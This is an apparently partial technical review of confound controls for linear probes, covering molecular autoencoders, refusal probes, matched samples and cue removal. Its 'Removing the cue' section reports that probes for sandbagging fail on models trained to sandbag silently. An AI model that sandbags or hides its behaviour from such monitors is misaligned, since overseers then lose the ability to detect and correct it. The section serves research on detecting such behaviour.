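| Descriptor | Raw R² | Confound-only R² | Residual R² | Share of total variance readable beyond the panel |
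|---|---|---|---|---|
| cLogP | 0.797 | 0.361 | 0.686 | 0.44 |
| TPSA | 0.806 | 0.379 | 0.686 | 0.43 |
| FractionCSP3 | 0.895 | 0.311 | 0.831 | 0.57 |
| Heavy-atom count | 0.975 | about 0.95 (estimate) | 0.655 | about 0.03 (estimate) |

The last column multiplies the residual R² by the share of variance that the panel leaves unexplained. For cLogP this is 0.686 × 0.639 = 0.44. The residual scores for cLogP and heavy-atom count look similar, but for heavy-atom count the probe predicts only a very small share of the original variance.

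Elabid and colleagues do not give a confound-only R² for heavy-atom count. The estimate of 0.95 is the square of its rank correlation with length, 0.976. Working backwards from the raw and residual scores gives 0.93, and a share of 0.05 in the last column. The two estimates differ partly because a rank correlation is not an ordinary correlation, and partly because the network may not encode the confounds perfectly linearly. By either estimate, the panel accounts for nearly all of the variation in heavy-atom count.

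What remains also has little to do with a molecule's size. The rules of SELFIES imply that, apart from a few rare symbols,

heavy atoms = length − branch symbols − ring symbols − symbols used as numbers

The panel includes length, branch tokens and ring tokens, so a linear regression removes them completely. The residualised heavy-atom count is therefore the count of symbols used as numbers, minus the panel's prediction of that count, with the sign reversed. If the panel's token counts already include number symbols such as `[Ring2]`, only those that look like atoms remain, such as the first `[C]` after the branch symbol in acetic acid. The residual probe would then predict details of the notation, such as how many side chains consist of a single atom.

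The number of rings has a related problem. Its raw R² of 0.938 and residual R² of 0.794 imply that the panel explains only about 70% of the variance. An exact count of ring symbols should explain nearly all of it, because each ring symbol closes one ring. The ring-token count is probably noisy, perhaps because it includes ring symbols used as numbers. Some of the residual score would then come from the confound itself.

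The panel's main limitation for cLogP, TPSA and FractionCSP3 is that it has no counts of individual atom symbols. Oxygen atoms appear in the string as `[O]` or `[=O]`, and many of the double bonds that lower FractionCSP3 appear as `[=C]`. A representation that recorded only how often each symbol occurs could therefore still predict much of all three descriptors after residualisation.

That limits what we can conclude from the residual scores, though it is not a reason to subtract the oxygen count from TPSA, since oxygen atoms are part of what TPSA measures. The scores are good evidence that the representation encodes a molecule's composition beyond the four statistics in the panel, but weaker evidence that it encodes how the atoms are connected. Elabid and colleagues acknowledge that the panel covers only a minimal set of shortcuts.

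### Three architectures

Elabid and colleagues trained three networks. The linear-attention and simple-attention networks produce all the symbols of a string at once, while the autoregressive network writes them one at a time. Each cell gives the raw R² followed by the residual R²:

| Descriptor | Linear attention | Simple attention | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | 0.956, 0.361 | 0.962, 0.381 | 0.975, 0.655 |
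| cLogP | 0.668, 0.541 | 0.683, 0.577 | 0.797, 0.686 |
| TPSA | 0.656, 0.465 | 0.699, 0.523 | 0.806, 0.686 |
| FractionCSP3 | 0.782, 0.677 | 0.784, 0.710 | 0.895, 0.831 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.596, 0.381 | 0.607, 0.396 | 0.703, 0.567 |

The autoregressive network has the highest scores throughout. Its lead over the linear-attention network in residual R² is largest for heavy-atom count, but as a share of total variance its lead is much larger for cLogP. The cLogP gap of 0.145 in residual R² is 9% of the total variance. The heavy-atom count gap of 0.29 is only between 1% and 2% of the total if the panel leaves 5% of the variance unexplained.

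The linear-attention network reconstructs strings best, despite having the lowest average probe scores. A network can evidently store a molecule accurately without storing its properties in linear form. The comparison doesn't show what makes the autoregressive network different, because it also has more layers and a different training objective. Training for the other two networks included predicting string length, which further favored encoding it.

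The scores are also less certain than reporting them to three decimal places implies. In a separate analysis, Elabid and colleagues replaced ordinary linear regression with ridge regression, and the autoregressive network's residual R² rose from 0.686 to 0.755 for cLogP and from 0.655 to 0.769 for heavy-atom count. They attribute the gains to the ridge penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 should make almost no difference with 635,522 training molecules and 256 coordinates. For the simple-attention network, the raw scores from the two methods agree to within 0.005. Something else, such as the data or the version of the network, probably differed between the two analyses of the autoregressive network.

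### Alignment with the confound directions

The median alignment with the confound directions was far above chance before residualisation and still above chance afterwards. The raw directions for molecular weight and heavy-atom count aligned strongly with the length direction, and the raw directions for ring descriptors aligned strongly with the ring-token direction.

These results add little evidence beyond the residual scores, because the subtraction largely explains the fall in alignment and correlated coordinates can produce the remaining overlap.

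Elabid and colleagues also compared the descriptors with each other:

| Pair of descriptors | Correlation in the data | Cosine of the probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight and heavy-atom count | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| TPSA and number of hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| FractionCSP3 and number of aromatic rings | −0.67 | −0.68 |
| Numbers of spiro and bridgehead atoms | 0.03 | 0.60 |

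Elabid and colleagues conclude from the close agreement in most pairs that the representation preserves chemical relationships, but the training penalty is a simpler explanation. It pushes the coordinates towards being uncorrelated with equal variance, and when they are, the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between the probes' predictions. Accurate predictions must correlate about as the descriptors do, whatever the network has learned about chemistry.

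Spiro atoms join two rings at a single point, and bridgehead atoms are where bridged rings meet. Elabid and colleagues suggest that the network groups these rare ring features together. But the probes explain only 9% and 15% of the variance in the two counts, so both probes may be detecting a cruder cue, such as the presence of many rings.

### Steering and the decoded molecules

A linear probe's prediction always rises along the probe direction, so that rise is no evidence that the direction controls the property. Elabid and colleagues therefore decoded the moved representations and measured the resulting molecules:

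1. Take the representation z₀ of a seed molecule.
2. Compute z₀ + t·w/‖w‖ for 100 values of t from −150 to 150, where w is the raw probe direction.
3. Decode each point into a SELFIES string and convert it to a molecule.
4. Calculate the descriptor from that molecule with RDKit.
5. Repeat for 50 seed molecules and plot the median and the middle half of the values.

This is a stricter test than a probe score, because moving along the direction could leave the decoder's output unchanged or change it erratically. In the linear-attention network, for example, the probe for cLogP had a residual R² of 0.541, yet the decoded molecules often stayed the same over a wide range of t and then changed abruptly. Elabid and colleagues also steered this network along confound, residual and random directions, and the effect of the raw direction was not clearly distinguishable from the effects of these other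 directions.

In the autoregressive network, the medians for cLogP, TPSA, FractionCSP3, hydrogen-bond acceptors, heavy-atom count and BertzCT (a measure of structural complexity) all rose fairly steadily with t. FractionCSP3 covered nearly its whole range. Ring counts changed less regularly, and the estimated difficulty of making the molecule was unstable.

This is good evidence that the raw directions affect what the decoder generates. But the median doesn't show how individual molecules change. It could rise smoothly even if each molecule's value jumped once, at a different t for each seed. The published curves for the autoregressive network also leave out the random and confound directions, which would show how specific the effect is.

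The distances are also very large. If the representations followed the standard normal distribution that training encourages, they would have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a typical norm of √256 = 16. A value of t = 150 would then be 150 standard deviations away. The penalty was weak, so the real spread may be larger, but the ends of the curves probably lie far from any real molecule. Valid outputs are not evidence against this, because SELFIES would turn even random symbols into a valid molecule.

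Elabid and colleagues steered along the raw directions, which contain the confounds. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and a linear probe can read the whole panel. The cosine between the cLogP direction and the direction for the panel's prediction of cLogP is then

√0.361 / √0.797 = 0.67

so each step along the cLogP direction also moves the representation two-thirds as far along this confound direction. Length is only one part of the panel, but a change in length would be no surprise.

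The curves track only the steered descriptor, not the length or heavy-atom count of the molecules, so it is unclear whether steering towards a higher cLogP changes the chemistry at a given size or mainly adds atoms. In RDKit's calculation, each CH₂ group added to a carbon chain raises cLogP by about 0.39. A longer saturated chain also raises FractionCSP3. It does not raise TPSA, which requires more polar atoms, but a larger molecule can have more of those too.

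Research on molecule design gives reason to take length seriously as a confound. Penalised logP, a common benchmark, is logP minus penalties for large rings and for molecules that are hard to make. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) limits the length of molecules because this score correlates with length. In its comparison, one method without a limit reached 45.0, while two with a limit reached 7.98 and 11.8. Another method without a limit reached only 5.30, so the search method matters too. *TRACE* (2026) limits molecules from every method to 60 heavy atoms, but one method using an autoencoder still produced top-scoring molecules with long oily chains.

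Elabid and colleagues could check for this without further training by plotting the length and heavy-atom count of the molecules they have already decoded. They could also steer along the residual cLogP direction and compare the result with steering along the length direction. If cLogP rose while length stayed constant, that would be much stronger evidence of chemical control.

### Whether the size descriptors are more than length

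Heavy-atom count and BertzCT correlate strongly with length (0.976 and 0.904). Elabid and colleagues argue that the representation nevertheless encodes them as more than length, mainly because both can still be steered. They add that the BertzCT direction aligns with the directions for ring count (cosine 0.78) and aromatic-ring count (0.86).

Steering cannot support this argument for heavy-atom count. A direction that encoded only string length would make the decoder write longer strings, which usually contain more atoms, so the steering curve would rise in the same way whether the direction encoded length or some richer concept of size. The residual score does not help much either, since it covers only about 3% to 5% of the total variance and probably reflects details of the notation.

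The argument is more convincing for BertzCT, which depends on how a molecule's atoms are connected. Its residual R² is 0.701. Squaring its correlation with length gives a confound-only R² of about 0.82, so around 0.13 of the total variance is readable beyond length. The share beyond the whole panel, calculated from the raw and residual scores, is 0.11. This suggests that the network encodes some aspect of complexity that the four statistics miss. The alignment with ring directions is weaker support, because BertzCT correlates at about 0.86 with the number of aromatic rings and the panel already includes a count of ring tokens.

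Elabid and colleagues also say that the confounding of BertzCT reflects a real relationship between the string and the molecule's structure. That seems right, because a molecule with more atoms and rings needs a longer string. Length is therefore partly a consequence of complexity, and the residual score probably understates how well the representation encodes complexity. But we still can't tell from this relationship whether the probe reads complexity or length.

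### Nonlinear probes

Elabid and colleagues also trained small neural networks as probes. These are the residual R² values for the autoregressive network:

| Descriptor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | 0.655 | 0.933 |
| cLogP | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| TPSA | 0.686 | 0.916 |
| FractionCSP3 | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| Spiro atoms | 0.073 | 0.608 |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.121 | 0.771 |
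| Mean of all 15 | 0.567 | 0.859 |

Part of the gap comes from the unexplained difference between the two linear methods. On the 14 descriptors for which Elabid and colleagues report both, the nonlinear probe beats ordinary regression by an average of 0.30 but ridge regression by only 0.24.

High nonlinear scores are also nearly inevitable in an autoencoder. The decoder rebuilds most strings correctly from the representation, and every descriptor can be computed from the string, so the representation must contain nearly all the information needed to compute every descriptor. A flexible enough probe could recover that information, even from a representation that simply stored the string in compressed form with no chemical organisation.

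Some of the nonlinear scores may come from the confounds, because the linear residualisation leaves behind any curved dependence on length and any interactions between the four statistics. Elabid and colleagues do not report how well a nonlinear regression on the panel predicts the descriptors. For cLogP, the nonlinear probe gains 0.215 over the linear one, which is 0.215 × 0.639 = 0.14 of the total variance. A nonlinear regression on the panel would need an R² of about 0.50 to explain all of this gain, compared with 0.361 for the linear regression. With the ridge probe as the baseline, it would need 0.45.

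A rise of that size is possible, so leftover confounds could explain much of the gain for cLogP. They could also contribute to the linear score, since a linear probe can recover curved functions of length if the representation contains them. But for spiro atoms, the gain is more than half of the residual variance. Length, branch tokens, ring tokens and entropy are weak predictors of whether two rings share exactly one atom, so most of that gain probably reflects information about the molecule's structure.

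Elabid and colleagues use the gap between nonlinear and linear scores to explain which properties can be steered. In their comparison with ridge probes, the six properties that steered well had an average gap of 0.152 after residualisation, compared with 0.396 for five properties that linear probes predicted poorly. This fits the idea that steering along a straight line works best when a property varies along one direction. But the number of rings steered less regularly than cLogP despite having a smaller gap (0.107), which Elabid and colleagues attribute to rings coming in whole numbers. A small gap does not guarantee smooth steering, so it is still necessary to decode the molecules.

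## Surface-only baselines, matched samples and reversed cues

A researcher can also test a probe without subtracting anything. For example, a predictor given only the count of each symbol in a SELFIES string would show how much of a cLogP score can be predicted from those counts alone.

### Training on the text alone

A surface-only baseline predicts the label from surface properties or the raw text, without the representation. The researcher trains it on the same labels as the probe and reports the margin, which is the probe's score minus the baseline's. If a linear probe can recover length from the representation, the margin in R² over a linear baseline that uses only length equals the incremental R², which is 0.18 in the worked example.

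The two measures differ when the representation does not contain length. For example, when it contains only half of s, the margin is −0.46. A positive margin over a good baseline is evidence that the representation contains information beyond the baseline's features, but a negative margin is not evidence against this.

A single surface-only baseline may miss shortcuts that another would detect. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) looks for shortcuts in datasets of human and AI-written text with two classifiers. The first uses 27 content-free features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks. The second uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those rare in the collection. Neutralising four formatting features lowered the first classifier's F1 by 0.20 to 0.27 but did not affect the second. In two collections of abstracts with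 almost no formatting cues, the TF-IDF classifier still separated the classes nearly perfectly.

The baseline can also be too powerful. Braun notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, and so can a sufficiently expressive text classifier. A classifier flexible enough to imitate the network would match every probe, so a probe's margin over the baseline is meaningful only relative to a stated set of baseline features.

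### Refusals and confabulations

A language model that does not know an answer may refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on the representation at the last prompt token to predict which would happen and whether an answer would be correct.

Dates are a confound for a probe of correctness, because a model knows little about events after its training data end. If a dataset contained only easy questions about earlier events and questions about later ones, the probe could succeed by detecting years such as 2025. Kazei therefore included obscure questions about earlier events in the set of 784. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, correctly answered 62.2% of the 143 questions on well-known earlier facts, 33.3% of the 153 on obscure earlier facts and 19.5% of the 488 on later events.

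Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines. One used word counts, and another used eight numbers such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The other two added the subject, and then both the subject and the category of question, to these numbers. These are the accuracies for Qwen:

| Target | Most common label | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
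| Correct, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On questions about events before the cutoff, the correctness probe is 32 points better than always guessing the most common label but only 3.0 points better than the best baseline, a margin smaller than the variation between test folds. The refusal probe has a larger margin, which persists among questions about later events. All of Qwen's refusals were to those questions, so the cutoff cannot explain the margin there.

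Both kinds of margin are somewhat uncertain. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for each probe but the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe. Qwen also graded its own answers. When a stricter model with web search graded them instead, the refusal probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

The refusal margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly, so the year in a question was probably almost enough to predict whether it refused, which left the probe little to add. On PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal margins were 18.4 and 25.4 points, and its correctness probe had margins of 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen's. A small margin on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about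 what a model represents in general.

A large margin does not show what the probe detects, either. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the refusal probe uses the last layer, which is one linear step from the scores that determine the first word. When Kazei converted the probe direction into next-token scores, the top ten tokens were all forms of "as". In samples of 30 post-cutoff questions each, all the refusals and 10% of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opening. If those rates hold generally, a rule based on the first word would be about 94% accurate after the cutoff, compared with 87.0% for the probe. The probe may therefore provide no information beyond the first word of the answer. Kazei describes the direction as a commitment to that opening, not general self-knowledge.

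### Giving the baseline a fair chance

A baseline can score lower merely because it was trained on too few examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. The paper's method, which transfers probes without new labels, reached 0.952, so its lead shrank from 0.116 to 0.048 when the baseline had more training data.

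A word-count classifier has to learn about each word separately, whereas a language model has already learned which words are similar. Part of a margin may therefore come from knowledge of synonyms. To control for this, a researcher can train a probe on the embedding layer, which gives each token a fixed vector before the network processes any context. The average of these vectors reflects which words occur and what they usually mean, but not their order. (Averaging matters because many prompts end in the same token, whose embedding alone would carry no information.)

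In one experiment on professional biographies, a linear probe on averaged embeddings distinguished nurses from professors with 89% accuracy. A probe on the fourth layer of another model reached 93%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that this task requires little beyond the meanings of individual words.

Unequal tuning can also weaken a baseline. *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, found that probes for malicious prompts learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests whether this criticism applies to a probe that detects a safety classifier's mistakes. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probe caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier missed, while word and character counts caught 7% to 56%. The smallest gap between the two methods was 21.6 percentage points.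 Both used the same data splits and calibration, but the baseline's penalty on large weights stayed at its default value, so tuning it might close some of the gap.

A researcher can also train one probe on the representation and the surface features together, instead of comparing two scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a problem with this approach. With 24,576 coordinates from the model and only a handful of surface features, the surface features received 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored about the same as the probe trained on the representation alone. Compressing the representation before adding the surface features fixed this. The same paper also compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Word counts from 48 tokens ranked 76% of 237 pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the probe, so the probe's accuracy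 on these pairs could come from word choice.

### Running the same analysis on the confounds

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend passing the confounds through exactly the same analysis as the main data. Their example is a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To control for order, A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect, and the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial:

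| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

A t-test finds no difference between the conditions. But if a researcher holds out run 1, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining runs, so a classifier trained on them learns that A is higher. In run 1, A is lower, so the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

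If reaction times depended only on trial order, a t-test on them would find no significant difference either, and the researcher would wrongly rule them out as an explanation. Classifying the reaction times with the same held-out runs would also give 0% accuracy and reveal the problem.

A surface-only baseline trains the probe on the confounds instead of the representation, keeping the same folds, scaling and classifier. It can detect differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose every complex sentence has 15 words, while half the simple ones have 5 and half have 25. Both classes average 15 words, but a threshold at 20 would classify 75% of a balanced sample correctly. Görgen and colleagues show that linear classifiers can exploit such differences in variance.

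They also recommend running the analysis on random data. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) describe an error that this would have caught in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*. In a pilot with 48 sentences, they whitened the representations using all the sentences, including the one to be held out. The representations had far more coordinates than there were sentences, and the prediction for each held-out sentence approached its true label.

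Centring the data can have this effect by itself. If the vectors of all 48 sentences add up to zero, the held-out vector is minus the sum of the other 47. A probe without a constant term that fits the other 47 labels exactly will then predict minus the sum of those labels. If all 48 labels also add up to zero, this prediction equals the held-out label. Random labels that add up to zero would produce the same perfect score. Li and colleagues retracted the pilot's results, and their larger study reversed all three of its conclusions.

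### Matching by length

The larger study tested whether sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise whole sentences, encode how many propositions a sentence contains. A proposition is a minimal self-contained unit of meaning. Human annotators had divided 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions. Li and colleagues trained ridge regressions on 5,062 of these and tested them on 539.

Longer sentences usually contain more propositions, so Li and colleagues report the predictor's raw rank correlation with the human count, its partial correlation given token count, and a test on matched pairs. The sentences in each pair have the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and the predictor has to identify the one with more, which guessing would get right half the time.

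| Predictor | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |
| Idea-density counter (CPIDR) | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Count of predicates | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |
| Probe on MiniLM (2021) | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |

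Token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes. Its partial correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.070 to 0.068, is uninformative because controlling token count for itself leaves nothing to correlate, so any nonzero value is an artefact of the calculation. The results for the probes and the two rule-based counters are informative. The probes' intervals all lie well above zero, while the counters do no better than chance on the pairs.

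The probes have a modest advantage. Token count accounts for about 66% of the variance in the ranks, and the probes account for another 5% to 8%, based on partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49.

The matched pairs support the same conclusion without assuming a particular relationship between length and the number of propositions. There are 2,341 pairs but only 539 sentences, so each sentence appears in almost nine pairs on average. The reported intervals of about ±2 percentage points treat the pairs as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Matching also leaves every other surface property free to vary. A baseline that counted commas and conjunctions would show whether the probes detect anything beyond these.

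Exact matching on length requires texts that have the same length but different labels, and these may be rare. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares mathematics problems, which require reasoning, with short trivia questions, which require recall. Token length alone predicted the label very well. After strict matching, only 20 examples remained, and they still differed in vocabulary and subject. Snoek and colleagues found with brain scans that discarding examples can also raise a score.

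Coarser matching keeps more data but may leave some difference in length. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tries several ways of grouping responses by token count and chooses the one for which a classifier using only token count has an AUROC closest to 0.5. This applies the logic of the same-analysis approach to the matching. After matching, the differences the study measured between its two groups of responses were still positive, although some comparisons required discarding many responses.

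### Reversing the cue

If a cue usually accompanies the concept, a researcher can write texts in which the cue suggests the opposite label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for requests to AI assistants. Its probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A joint prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

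They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 ordinary and 220 misleading ones. One misleading request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. These are the joint accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B and three baselines:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
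|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Separate sentence-embedding model (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's margin over word counts doubles from 11 points to 22, which is good evidence that it uses more than individual words. But its own accuracy falls by 34 points, so it probably relies partly on the same cues. Probes on three other models gave similar results, between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests.

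The misleading set reverses some cues better than others. A classifier that always followed the misleading cue would score 0% on the property that the cue targets. The word-count classifier scored 61% on outside information, 44% on processing and 79% on changes to the world, while the probe scored 73%, 67% and 97%. The wording intended to mislead about changes to the world evidently did not often mislead the word-count classifier, so the probe's 97% is less impressive than it looks.

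One language model wrote the requests, and another screened them by predicting their labels without seeing the proposed labels. This screening may select requests that are easy for language models, which would favour the probes. Choo and colleagues report no human accuracy on the misleading requests, so some of the probe's errors may be due to ambiguous wording.

Another experiment used training data in which two features were perfectly correlated, to see which one a probe would follow. For example, a probe trained on Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish Spanish code from English prose followed the language when tested on Spanish prose and English code. The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and assigned each feature a single strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which feature a probe would follow in 96.5% of the pairs left out when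 calculating the strengths.

A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose the average representation is μ + a + b for Spanish code and μ − a − b for English prose, where a encodes the language and b encodes code versus prose. A strongly penalised probe points roughly along the difference between the averages, so its direction is proportional to a + b. Spanish prose has an average of μ + a − b, and its score relative to the midpoint μ is

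(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

If this is positive, the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, so it follows whichever feature moves the representation further, as with length in the invented sentences. In the experiment, language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe trained to detect lies could easily detect another feature instead, if that feature accompanied lies in the training data.

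The result shows only what the probe learned. In the calculation, the representation still contains b when a is larger, and a probe trained on all four combinations could recover b. The remedy is to add training examples in which the features disagree. When trained on three of the four combinations, the classifier labeled the fourth correctly in 69% of pairs, and most failures occurred when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one.

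### Removing the cue

Deleting a cue is often easier than reversing it. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that such probes act as keyword counters.

The drop is strong evidence that the probes' rankings depend on those words. But a probe with no information left would score 0.5, not 0.10. Reversing the probe's sign would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the edited prompts still differ in a way the probe can detect. The difference might come from the remaining words or from damage caused by the deletions, and it need not involve intent. *The Illusion of Intent* also tests malicious and benign prompts that use the same vocabulary. This test avoids deletion and is probably the better test of intent.

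*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removes longer passages. It studies probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, where a system prompt or the model's written reasoning may reveal the behaviour. Filtering out this evidence lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also uses models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it:

| Behaviour | Unfiltered text | Models that do not mention it |
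|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The near-chance score for sandbagging is more consistent with a loss of signal than the reversed score for malicious intent is. This is a serious weakness in a probe meant to catch models that hide their behaviour. However, training a model to stay silent may also change how it represents the behaviour, so a probe could fail even if the information were still present in another form.

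Whether the removed text was a confound depends on the concept. "She stayed because it rained" is a complex sentence, but deleting "because" leaves "She stayed it rained", which no longer contains a clear subordinate clause. A complexity probe's output should change, so a drop in its score would not be evidence of a flaw. Similarly, a written plan to sandbag is evidence of sandbagging, so detecting it is not an error. If the probe's score drops when the plan is removed, that shows only that the probe depends on the model writing the plan down.

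Deletion can also take a probe outside its training distribution. If it learned from fluent text, it may fail on "She stayed it rained" simply because the sentence is odd. Three controls help to separate these explanations:

1. Ask people to label the edited texts. If they can't, the deletion has removed evidence for the concept itself.
2. Delete equally many words that do not predict the label, and compare the drops.
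3. Train a new probe on edited texts and test it on other edited texts. If its score recovers, the information was still there and the original probe had failed to use it.

Deletion works well when the cue has little to do with the concept. In the experiment on biographies, every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor was a man, or the reverse. A probe for profession was only 63% accurate on test data without this correlation. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles and training a new probe on the same layer raised accuracy to 86.5%. A probe on an earlier layer reached 93.7%, about as high as one trained on balanced data.

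### Assumptions, costs and blind spots

Surface-only baselines and matched samples test whether the representation contains more than the cue, while reversing or removing the cue tests what a particular trained probe relies on. A probe that relies on the cue can therefore fail when the cue is reversed, even though the representation encodes the concept.

| Check | What it assumes | Cost | What it can miss |
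|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-only or embedding-layer baseline | The baseline has relevant features, enough examples and proper tuning | Low | Cues outside the baseline, and concepts in representations that score below it |
| Same analysis on the confounds | The researcher has measured the confounds | Low | Unmeasured confounds |
| Matched samples | Texts with equal values of the confound have different labels | Often most of the data | Properties left unmatched, and texts without a match |
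| Reversed cues | The correct label stays clear when the cue conflicts with it | New texts and careful labelling | Cues that nobody thought to reverse |
| Removed cues | The remaining text still expresses the concept and looks normal to the network | Editing, control deletions and a new probe | Other words that carry the same cue |

The baseline and the same-analysis test take little enough work to run before the others, and their results can help researchers choose what to match or reverse. For instance, if a baseline using counts of individual words scores well but one using text length does not, matching on length would waste data, and pairs of texts with the same vocabulary would be more useful.
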